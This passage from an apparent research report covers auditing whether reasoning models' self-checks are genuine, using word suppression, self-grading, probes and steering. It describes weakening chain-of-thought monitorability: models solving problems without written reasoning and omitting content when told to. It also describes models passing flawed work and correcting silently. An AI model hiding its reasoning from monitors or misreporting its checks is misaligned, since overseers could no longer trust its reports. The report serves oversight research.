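| Hollow check | 408 with the check, 408 without it | 398 with the check, 398 without it |

The two models differ only in the right-hand column. Deleting checks from correct work changes nothing for either model.

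Combining the two columns hides most of the difference between the models. Suppose 90% of first answers are right, there are no false alarms, and the sound and hollow models correct 60% and 15% of their wrong answers, as in the earlier examples. Deleting the checks then changes 6% of the sound model's answers and 1.5% of the hollow model's. By the formula used for injected errors, an auditor would need about 276 problems per model for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the auditor looked only at wrong first answers, about 15 per model would be enough, although the formula is rough for such a small sample. Finding 15 wrong answers would still take about 150 problems.

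An auditor could cut each transcript after the first complete answer and keep the cases where that answer is wrong. Cutting mid-calculation would count unfinished work as a mistake. The model would then continue several times from the same point, with its checks suppressed in some of the runs. If it reaches the right answer more often when it is free to check, the checks help. The cases with right first answers can serve as controls.

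One experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes close to the right-hand column. They took correct self-checks with negligible scores, placed them after faulty steps, and kept the cases in which the model followed those steps to a wrong answer despite the check. When they adjusted the model's activations to increase its attention to the check, it reached the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. The model had failed to use the check, which is the last of the four stages described at the start of the report. A hollow check more often fails earlier, by declaring a wrong step correct.

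This also makes it risky to delete low-scoring steps from training data. Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from 300 transcripts and fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on the rest. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, and its transcripts shrank by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens. (The paper gives the cut as 66%, but that is roughly the share that remained.) On grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. The fine-tuning made the model more efficient, but a check that had nothing to correct in one transcript might have caught an error in another.

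### Banning the word "wait"

Several groups have suppressed checks on a larger scale, mainly to save tokens. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) listed 17 words that often open a reflection, including "wait", "hmm", "check", "verify", "but" and "alternatively", and made it practically impossible for the model to write them.

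The experiments used three models trained with reinforcement learning (QwQ-32B, Phi4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-32B) and problems from AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AMC is an easier competition than AIME. Transcripts became 13% to 31% shorter, and changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 6.0 points.

The models kept checking despite the ban on these words, so the result doesn't show that their checks were useless. In one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and substituted its solution into both original equations. Without the ban, it had derived essentially the same algebra five times. It evidently could check without the words, which is a problem for any test that relies on removing the words to remove the checking.

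The distilled models Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B reacted differently, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that distillation had made these models dependent on the familiar wording. The loss probably isn't all due to missing checks. When Long and colleagues suppressed only rechecks in Qwen3-8B, its AIME 2025 score fell by 1.0 point. Their method left the model free to change its approach, whereas the word ban also covered "alternatively" and "another", which often introduce a new approach.

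In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove only the checks that confirm what the model has already written. They had a language model label the reflections in 500 transcripts, and found that a small DeepSeek model assigned a lower probability to starting a confirming reflection than to starting other kinds. Where it started a confirming reflection, it might just as easily have continued with the solution. So they blocked "wait" only when its probability was below a threshold.

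They tested five models on AIME 2024, AMC 2023, GSM8K and MATH-500. At each model's preferred threshold, transcripts became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter and average accuracy changed by no more than 0.7 points either way. They picked the thresholds from these same results, which biases the results in the method's favor. Blocking more confident uses of "wait" did more harm on hard problems. At a threshold of 0.9, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 70.4% to 66.3%.

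This suggests a test that doesn't delete anything. In a sound model, "wait" should be more probable after a wrong step than after a right one. An auditor with access to the probabilities could measure that difference in the reference and suspect models. If the suspect model writes "wait" as often as the reference but the difference has disappeared, errors no longer make the word more likely. The 3-bit DeepSeek model, which hesitated more and abandoned many right answers, would be a good one to test first.

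For the selective version of their method, Long and colleagues collected 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems and had GPT-5 label each one as necessary or unnecessary. When the model began a new recheck, a program looked up the 30 most similar ones and intervened if more than 80% of them were labeled unnecessary. The largest reduction in tokens was 16.8%, for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 95.8% to 97.2%. The 20.3% in the paper's abstract comes from suppressing every recheck. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose 2.3 points for Qwen3-8B but fell 2.9 points for both QwQ-32B and the 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model.

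The program inserted a sentence to stop the model from rechecking, and the wording affected how well this worked. After "No need to check", the model often tried to check again, sometimes in a loop. A firm statement that the result needed no further checking worked better. Experimenters who suppress checks therefore need to count how many still occur.

All three groups tested QwQ-32B on the same two competitions, so their results are easy to compare.

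| Method | AMC 2023 accuracy | Change in length | AIME 2024 accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banning 17 words | 91.3% → 95.5% | −30.2% | 73.3% → 71.3% | −15.8% |
| Blocking "wait" when it is improbable | 98.8% → 98.4% | −11.8% | 78.3% → 77.1% | −8.5% |
| Skipping rechecks judged unnecessary | 97.5% → 95.0% | −10.9% | 79.2% → 83.3% | −9.5% |

Unaltered QwQ-32B scores from 91.3% to 98.8% on AMC and from 73.3% to 79.2% on AIME, depending on which of the three groups tested it. These differences are larger than the effect of any of the methods. For instance, the gain from banning words on AMC only brings the model closer to the baselines the other two groups measured. An auditor therefore can't compare a suspect model's result with a published one, and has to run the reference model under the same conditions.

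These studies report accuracy over whole benchmarks and don't separate problems where the model's first answer was right from those where it was wrong. They do show that removing much of the checking language from a model with working self-checks may barely change its score. The same result in a suspect model is therefore not evidence that its checking language doesn't reflect real checking.

### Asking the model to grade itself

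An auditor can also compare a model's verdict on its own work with a second verdict on the same work. Suppose a model's transcript wrongly ends with "Yes, that is correct. The total is 398." The auditor copies the solution without that verdict, opens a new conversation and asks the model whether the solution is right. If the model now spots the error, it can still recognise it but didn't do so while it was working. If it passes the solution again, it may be unable to see the error, or it may have made the same slip twice.

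Two verdicts can agree very often without meaning much. If each passes 95% of solutions at random, they will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. If the verdicts in this example agreed 92% of the time, κ would be only 0.16. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, since a model can be wrong in the same way twice. The auditor still needs to know which solutions are wrong, and should report the detection rate on those separately.

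Some disagreement is normal because the solution in a new conversation is part of the user's message, and Tsui's experiments with injected errors showed that many models correct a user's errors more readily than their own. A suspect model that catches more errors in the new conversation than in its transcript may therefore be behaving as it always did. A wider gap than the reference model's would be the warning sign, especially if the suspect model has kept its usual checking language and still grades well when asked. No published study appears to have made this comparison for a reasoning model before and after an alteration.

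Self-grading works through ordinary requests, so an auditor can use it on a commercial service that doesn't allow transcript editing. But asking a model to grade its work strongly hints that the work may contain a mistake. A model can do well with that hint and still fail to check properly when nobody asks.

### Right answers with faulty steps

The final answer can also sway a model's verdict. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, using solutions with the right answer but flawed reasoning. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and removed a necessary step, shuffled the steps, or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument. In a fourth version, they left the solution unchanged but removed from the question a fact that the solution needed.

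A grader that only solves the problem and compares answers will pass all of these solutions. It has to read the steps to catch the flaws. Nine reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, were given six worked examples and graded each solution from 0 to 3. A score below 3 counted as noticing a flaw. The researchers also recruited 195 people to solve grade-school problems and grade solutions to them.

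| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or higher | 80.8% |
| Passing a sound solution | 90.5% or higher | 83.1% |
| Flagging a solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or higher | 80.3% |
| Flagging faulty steps with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 did worst on the last task and Claude Fable 5 did best. Both flagged nearly every solution with a wrong answer, so a test that used only wrong answers would have shown little difference between them.

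In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The student's solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited the student with explaining that the number of trucks plus twice that number equals 60, although the student never explained this.

The comparison with people is a little unfair to the models because the people graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on them. Some of the flaws are also debatable. A reasonable teacher might forgive a missing step in an easy problem, and people were close to chance at noticing one. The models were much better at spotting circular arguments, despite GPT-6 Astra's lapse.

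The evidence that answers sway the verdicts is stronger, because it comes from changing only the answer. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer without changing the steps. The models reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of their verdicts. They were right to reject the changed solutions, but the steps were just as faulty before the change, so the earlier verdicts must have depended heavily on the answer.

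The models also wrote more when grading these flawed solutions than when solving the problems, so a long check isn't necessarily a careful one. Many of them solved the problem again and looked for a match. That is a reasonable way to check someone else's answer, but a weaker way for a model to check its own, because it may repeat its original mistake.

An auditor could build a similar test from a model's own solutions, covering every combination of sound or faulty steps and right or wrong answers. The key measure is how much the pass rate drops when the steps are faulty but the answer is still right. The published ranges imply a drop of at least 42 points for GPT-5, which passed 48.4% of the faulty solutions, and at least 74 points for Claude Fable 5. A smaller drop after fine-tuning or compression would suggest that the model had stopped checking the steps, even if it still caught every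 wrong answer. Sun and colleagues didn't test altered models or have models grade their own work, so nobody knows how much smaller the drop would be.

### Repeating the verdict

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same check can produce different verdicts. Repeating it shows whether the model misses an error consistently or only sometimes. A model that passes a wrong solution in four of eight attempts can sometimes detect the error, but one that passes it all eight times probably can't detect it under those conditions.

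Consistency alone is weak evidence that a self-check works. A check that always ends in "yes, that is correct" is perfectly consistent but detects no errors. A check that flags 30% of solutions at random will give the same verdict on two runs only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but one that always flags the same 30% may be flagging correct solutions and missing incorrect ones.

The results also depend on how the auditor combines the verdicts. Suppose a model flags a certain wrong solution half the time and flags correct ones 5% of the time. If one flag in five attempts is enough to reject a solution, the model catches the error 97% of the time but also rejects 23% of correct solutions. If three flags are required, it rejects almost no correct solutions but catches the error only half the time, which is no better than a single verdict. A simpler method is to record the average share of flags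 on wrong solutions and on correct ones, and to compare both averages with the reference model's.

### Checking without writing

Every test in this section assumes that the model does its checking in the written check. That assumption is getting weaker as models learn to do more without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

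In one of the institute's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports the results by how long the problems would take a student who is good at mathematics competitions. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

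AIME gives competitors three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each, so GPT-6 Astra can probably solve many of them without writing anything. The other problem sets in the suppression experiments above are easier still. When the model can solve a problem this way, deleting a check may have no effect because the model never needed the transcript. It may also have found and fixed a slip before writing the first line, which counts as self-checking under the definition used here, but none of these tests would detect it.

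Newer models are also better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. When the institute told models to leave out certain content, recent ones succeeded more often than earlier ones, although they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The finding covers only models explicitly told to do this. Still, it means that if a transcript shows no doubt, that is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model had none.

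The problem is likely to grow, because changes that developers pursue anyway also help models reason without a written transcript. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and after some changes to their design.

Unwritten reasoning can also distort a comparison between two models. If compression damages a model's ability to reason without writing, the model will depend more on its transcript. Deleting its checks may then do more harm than deleting the reference model's, which would make the damaged model look like the better checker. We can't tell from Zhao and colleagues' scores how much this matters. The larger models in their study tended to have fewer negligible steps, whereas we would expect more if stronger models simply relied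 less on what they write.

An auditor can limit this problem by first asking both models to answer without writing out any steps, and keeping only the questions that neither can solve that way, so that the written steps have to contribute something. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, those questions would have to be much harder than MATH-500, and probably harder than most of AIME.

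## Reading error signals from inside the model

If a model checks its work without writing anything down, the check must happen in its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Anyone with the model's weights can record these activations and look for signs that the model has detected an error. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from the activations, in this case whether an answer is right.

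### How to train a probe

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, had six reasoning models solve problems in mathematics and logic. They split each transcript wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" opened a new line of reasoning. Another language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted each piece's answer and marked it right or wrong. They also recorded the activations of the reasoning model's last layer at the end of each piece. Each piece therefore gave them a vector *h* of activations and a label *y*, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

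A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise

−Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is small when *p* is near 1 for right answers and near 0 for wrong ones. The reasoning model itself doesn't change. Most intermediate answers from a strong model are right, so Zhang and colleagues adjusted the sum to stop the right answers from dominating it. They also tried probes with an extra layer, but in many cases the plain linear version was good enough. The last step is to test the probe on new problems, because a probe with thousands of weights can easily memorise its training examples.

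The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher *p* than a randomly chosen wrong one. If a probe gives two right answers 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong answers 0.8 and 0.2, three of the four right-wrong pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so it doesn't show how many errors the probe would catch at a particular cut-off.

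### Early evidence of an error signal

Nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' probes had an AUROC above 0.7 on new problems of the same kind. The best, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME problems, exceeded 0.9. The probabilities were also fairly accurate. When a probe gave a group of answers an 80% chance of being right, for example, usually between 70% and 90% of them were right.

The probes transferred to some, but not all, other kinds of problems. The table shows their AUROC for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

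| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

On AIME, all three probes ranked answers fairly well, but their probabilities were off by an average of 25 to 31 points. A cut-off chosen on easy problems would therefore be badly wrong on hard ones.

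The signal seems to depend on the model's training. Zhang and colleagues compared the distilled Llama model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from the same family that wasn't trained on long transcripts. The probe on the chat model was much worse at predicting whether that model's answers were right. If fine-tuning on long transcripts can strengthen the signal, other fine-tuning might weaken it.

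Part of the error signal appears before the model reaches an answer. For the distilled Llama model on MATH, a probe at the end of a piece of reasoning was 79% accurate, and a probe a tenth of the way through was within about 14 points of that. This early signal may partly reflect how hard the problem is, since the model can't detect an error it hasn't made yet.

The models didn't fully use the information that the probes could read. Zhang and colleagues stopped a model once the probe's confidence in an answer was high enough, which cut the number of tokens it wrote by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. So even an unaltered model can keep rechecking an answer when it has an internal signal that the answer is right. A gap between what a probe reads and what the model does isn't proof of damage unless the gap is wider than in the reference model.

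### Errors the probes miss

Later work has been less encouraging about which errors probes can catch. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on hard mathematics problems. To sort the wrong transcripts, they resumed each one from many points, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer.

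In some transcripts the model had almost no chance from the start. Others were near misses, where the model could still have succeeded from every point tested. In the rest, the model had a reasonable chance until a particular step, after which at most one continuation in ten succeeded. That step might be a sign error that makes the later work wrong, which is the kind of mistake self-checking should catch.

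A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. However, with a cut-off of 0.5, it passed 81% of the larger model's transcripts with a fatal step and about the same share of its hopeless transcripts, compared with 47% of its near misses. A higher cut-off would catch more of the fatal-step and hopeless transcripts but would also flag more right answers.

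Features of the text alone were enough to achieve most of the probe's success. A classifier that used only eleven of them, including the frequency of checking and backtracking sentences and the position of the answer, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand that only a lead of 0.05 over this classifier would count as evidence that the probe was using the activations, and the probe fell short of that for both models.

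A probe's ranking of failures also depends on its training target. A second probe used the same activations but was trained on how often the model recovered from each point, and it ranked the failures in the opposite order. For the larger model, the first probe rated a transcript with a fatal step as more likely to be right than a near miss in 76% of pairs, and the second did so in 40%. An auditor who uses only one probe may therefore mistake an effect of the probe's training for a fact about the model.

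Finding the fatal step was harder still. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that ignores the content and always guesses a step at a fixed fraction of the way through the transcript. The rule works surprisingly well because the typical fatal step comes 70% to 75% of the way through. A probe trained to locate the step in the smaller model's transcripts did not beat the rule in any of ten runs on 2,289 transcripts. An average of five such probes did beat it, but only with one of two training settings.

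Despite this result, the activations may still contain the error's location. The labels came from a handful of continuations per point and are noisy, which Subhnil and colleagues think is the main limit. They also recorded some activations at the wrong place in the transcript. For now, resuming a solution from several points is a better way to find where it went wrong, though it takes more computation.

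### Probes on a new benchmark

Probes for computer code have a similar weakness. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then judge each one with a single "Yes" or "No". The verdicts were only moderately reliable, with 57% to 74% correct when averaged over working and faulty programs.

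The researchers trained one set of probes to predict whether the program worked and another to predict whether the model's verdict was correct. The second set comes closer to measuring whether a self-check can be trusted. They then tested the probes on programs in another language and on a different benchmark. The table gives the AUROC of ordinary linear probes.

| Model | What the probe predicts | Same language | New language | Same benchmark | New benchmark |
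|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Program works | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Verdict is correct | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Program works | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Verdict is correct | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The new benchmark contains practical tasks instead of programming puzzles. It is also harder for every method, so the change in task type doesn't explain the whole drop. But the probes for the verdicts did no better than guessing on this benchmark.

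Even the better scores overstate how well a probe recognises individual errors, because a probe can score well across many problems by learning which ones are hard for the model. When Campos and colleagues compared working programs only with faulty ones for the same problem, in a new language, every method's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.64. An auditor of self-checking needs this within-problem score, because recognising that a problem is hard is different from noticing an error.

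### Recovery after the thinking ends

Researchers can also look for error signals by injecting a mistake and comparing the model's activations with those from a clean run. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* does this with three distilled DeepSeek models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and with Qwen3-4B. Each model writes out its thinking, then a separate short solution with the final answer. GPT-5 wrote the start of the thinking, ending it with an arithmetic mistake, and the model being tested continued from there.

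One problem concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the altered thinking, 3 + 4 is 6, so she sells ten eggs. The 32-billion-parameter model kept this error and concluded that she makes $20. Then, without mentioning the change, it correctly wrote in the solution that 3 + 4 is 7, that nine eggs are left and that she makes $18.

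The DeepSeek models recovered silently in this way in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K cases, and openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. On MATH-500, they recovered silently in 41% to 59%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected the mistake openly in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and recovered silently in 20.1%. Anyone counting only open corrections would badly underestimate how often the DeepSeek models recovered.

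The models rarely recovered like this from their own mistakes. In ordinary runs on GSM8K, wrong thinking followed by a right answer made up at most 1.9% of cases. That is partly because the thinking was seldom wrong, but the published figures imply that even when it was, the DeepSeek models recovered only 7–11% of the time, compared with more than half the time for injected errors. The paper's explanation is that the models activate their hidden ability to criticise only when an error is injected. A simpler explanation, suggested by the earlier experiments with synthetic errors, is that natural mistakes tend to occur where the calculation is hard for the model.

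### Noticing the error or starting again

As with other silent recoveries, the model might have remembered the answer or solved the problem again without using the faulty thinking. The researchers ran a control for memory and several variations to test whether it had solved the problem again. The table shows how often each model recovered silently on GSM8K.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek 8B | DeepSeek 14B | DeepSeek 32B |
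|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| New problems with changed names and numbers | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| Question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Solution begins "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| Thinking ends right after the error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |

The second row is good evidence that the models don't recover by remembering the answers. After GPT-5 rewrote each problem to have a new answer, the models recovered about as often as on the original problems, or more often.

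The evidence against re-solving is weaker. Hiding the question was meant to force the model to rely on the faulty thinking, but the thinking usually repeats the facts. In Janet's case it still contains the 16 eggs, the three for breakfast, the four for muffins and the price, which are enough to solve the problem without the question. The model was also told to rely on the thinking, but in the printed example it begins as instructed and then adds 3 and 4 again. Qwen3-4B recovered most often when its thinking stopped at the error and it had to work out the rest in the solution.

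Re-solving could still be useful for getting the right answer, but it doesn't require the model to detect anything, and it works only if the model gets the calculation right the second time.

### A direction for criticism

To look for a sign of detection, the researchers took 1,000 GSM8K training problems and compared two runs on each. In one the thinking was right, and in the other it was wrong but the model recovered. Both runs ended in the right answer. They averaged the activations over the solution in each run and subtracted one average from the other:

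*v* = mean(*h* with an injected error and silent recovery) − mean(*h* with correct thinking).

The vector *v* is called the critique vector. When it was converted into scores for words, the highest-scoring words included "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and the Chinese for "but actually" for the largest DeepSeek model.

They then steered the model by adding a multiple of this vector to the activations of one layer while the model worked, changing *h* to *h* + α*v*. With α = 1 the model should become more critical, and with α = −1 less so. They tested this on ProcessBench, a set of worked solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Adding the vector raised by about 5% the share of faulty solutions in which the models found the error, and subtracting it lowered that share. In Qwen3-4B, adding the vector also made the model somewhat more likely to find fault with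 correct solutions.

Steering had a larger effect on recovery. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reached the right answer after 77% of the injected GSM8K errors. Adding the vector raised this to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered it to just over 50%. Steering towards the model's internal representation of the word "wrong" had only small and inconsistent effects on error detection.

Subtracting a vector derived from MATH-500 problems did more harm. On two harder parts of ProcessBench, it cut the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 20 points and the 14-billion-parameter model's by 16. This is the closest thing in this literature to a control for turning down error detection in a general reasoning model. It could be a useful test case for detectors, but it isn't yet a case of hollow checking, because nobody counted the checking language that remained. The vector seems to promote words like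 "Wait", so subtracting it may well remove some of them.

The meaning of the vector is less certain. A probe could tell recovered runs from clean runs almost perfectly, but it might only have been detecting the strangeness of the altered thinking. To find out, the researchers applied the probe to runs in which the model had not recovered. A probe that responded only to recovery would have rejected nearly all of these runs, but in the original experiment it classed 64% to 68% of them as recovered. So the altered thinking probably accounts for part of the signal.

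A new probe, trained only on runs with an injected error, separated those that recovered from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. Because every run had an injected error, the altered thinking can't be the whole explanation. But the activations came from the written solution, which was correct in the runs that recovered and wrong in the others. The probe may have picked up that difference rather than the model's earlier detection of the error.

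### Registering an error and reporting it

A model can also distinguish right from wrong solutions internally without being able to say which is which. *Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, calls the first ability perception and the second verbalization, and separates the two. It mainly concerns base models, which have been trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants.

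In improved tests on eleven models from five families, every model distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning on every problem. The Qwen and distilled DeepSeek models could also express the difference as a YES or NO, but the base versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 almost entirely failed to. The first tests had suggested that the models couldn't verify mathematics at all. Those tests altered the reasoning but left the final answer in place, so they couldn't show whether the models were reading the reasoning.

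Five minutes of light fine-tuning (LoRA, described earlier) on 1,000 examples of YES and NO verdicts fixed this. The 8-billion-weight Llama model could then state verdicts that depended on the solution, and its internal perception of errors was unchanged.

If so little training can connect a verdict to an existing internal distinction, a similar amount might disconnect the two. The paper didn't test this. A model altered in that way might still represent 17 × 4 = 58 as wrong but write "Yes, that is correct". Its transcript would show checks that fail to catch errors, while a probe would find the internal distinction intact.

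### Probes on quantized models

The evidence on whether a probe still works on an altered model comes mostly from questions about facts. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained linear probes on three 4-bit chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models read true and false answers to the same questions, and the probes classified each answer as true or false. At the best layer, their AUROC was between 0.904 and 1.000.

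So 4-bit models can hold a strong signal about whether a statement is true. But Aiersilan didn't test the same models at full precision, so it isn't clear how much quantization weakened the signal. These also weren't reasoning models, and the answers came from the benchmarks. Recognising a false statement that someone else has written is easier than catching a slip in a long calculation.

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) directly compares Llama-3-8B at 4-bit and 16-bit precision, though only in a small part of the paper. The last layer's activations were almost the same at both precisions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means two vectors point the same way). A probe trained on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.72 on other trivia questions. On questions that have no answer, it was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44 at 4 bits and 0.43 at 16. A probe on layer 8 of the 16-bit model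 did a little better, at 0.63.

The similarity suggests that a reference model's probe will often work on a 4-bit version. It doesn't guarantee this, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 differ by a fifth of that length. If the error signal makes up only a small part of the activations, quantization could distort it considerably while barely changing the average similarity. The probe failed on the unanswerable questions at both precisions, so those results can't show whether quantization damages a working signal.

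Lower precision can cause a different kind of damage. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well Llama-3.1-8B recalled facts after they quantized it to several precisions with GPTQ, a common method. At 4 bits, the right answer usually stayed among the model's top five candidates even when it was no longer first. It was still detectable in the middle and later layers, but the signal was weaker. At 2 bits, the right answer's rank fell into the thousands, and it was not detectable in any layer.

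Zhou and colleagues tested whether the quantized model could still use a good signal by copying activations into it from the original model, a method called activation patching. At 4 bits, correcting the activations at one important word in the early layers largely restored the right answer, so the later layers were evidently still working but had been receiving a degraded signal. At 2 bits, the same correction had no effect, so the later layers could no longer use a good signal even when they received one.

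The kind of damage doesn't depend only on the number of bits. The nearly 2-bit Qwen model described earlier, which used a different quantization method, still solved 40.5% of its mathematics problems. Recalling a fact is also much simpler than checking a solution, so a precision that leaves recall almost intact could still impair checking.

### A signal that no longer affects the output

Hollow checking could therefore have two internal causes, and the transcripts could be identical. One is that the error signal is gone, so the model writes "Yes, that is correct" because it has no internal sign that 58 is wrong. The other is that the signal is still there but no longer affects what the model writes.

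A probe can distinguish a model that has lost its internal error signal from one that still has the signal but no longer acts on it. However, an auditor who uses only a probe will wrongly pass the second kind of model. Suppose a probe flags 80% of wrong steps in both the reference model and the suspect, but the reference model itself catches 60% of wrong steps and the suspect catches 15%. The auditor would see no difference between the two models, even though the suspect now misses most of its errors.

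Conversely, the activations that decide a model's verdict can contain almost no information about whether it is right. Campos and colleagues searched the models' activations for a small part that controls the "Yes" or "No" verdict. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, copying this part from one input to another gave the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time. But a probe on the same part predicted whether the verdict was correct with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than a probe on a randomly chosen part.

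Showing that the model uses a signal requires an intervention such as steering, patching, or turning off components, as with the three attention heads in the Countdown model. If adding the critique vector makes a suspect model catch more errors, this shows that its later layers can still respond to such a signal, but not that the model was producing the signal on its own.

### Comparing two models from the inside

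No published study appears to have tracked a reasoning model's internal error signal through fine-tuning, pruning or quantization while also measuring whether the model caught its errors. The methods already exist, and an auditor with the weights from before and after such a change could combine them as follows.

1. Prepare pairs of transcripts that are the same except for one wrong step, and cut both just after it. Include natural errors as well as synthetic ones.
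2. Have both models read all the transcripts, and record their activations at the cut.
3. Train a probe on the reference model's activations, choose its layer and cut-off, and test it on new problems.
4. Apply this probe, unchanged, to the suspect model.
5. Train a new probe on the suspect model's activations, with the same problems and the same choice of layers.
6. Let both models continue from every cut, and measure how often each one detects the error and how often it raises a false alarm.

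The retrained probe is necessary because fine-tuning may change the direction along which the suspect model represents errors. The old probe would then fail even though the information is intact. A linear probe is the best choice for both models because a more powerful one might learn to work out the answer itself, and its accuracy would then reflect its own ability instead of the model's.

| Reference model's probe, on the suspect | Retrained probe | Error detection in the transcript | Likely explanation |
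|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Unchanged | No sign of damage |
| Fails | Works | Unchanged | The signal has moved, but the model still uses it |
| Works | Works | Lower | The signal remains but affects the output less |
| Fails | Works | Lower | The signal has moved, and the model no longer uses it properly |
| Fails | Fails | Lower | The signal is gone, or a linear probe can't read it |
| Fails | Fails | Unchanged | The model detects errors in a way the probes don't capture |

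A retrained probe alone would miss the cases in the third and fourth rows. If the two models have the same layers, the auditor can also patch the reference model's activations into the suspect. If the suspect then catches more errors, its later layers still work and the signal was reaching them in a damaged form. If it doesn't, the fault is probably in the later layers. Heavy fine-tuning may change the activations so much that patching no longer makes sense, so the auditor should first try it on clean transcripts to check that it does no harm.

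The two transcripts in each pair differ by only one number, so their length, wording and difficulty barely help a probe tell which one contains the error. This matters because much of a probe's score can come from the surface of the text. In Subhnil and colleagues' larger model, text features alone gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.81 for the probe. Both models in an audit read the same transcripts, so a suspect model that had completely lost its error signal could still have a probe score of about 0.77, and an auditor might easily dismiss that small drop as noise.

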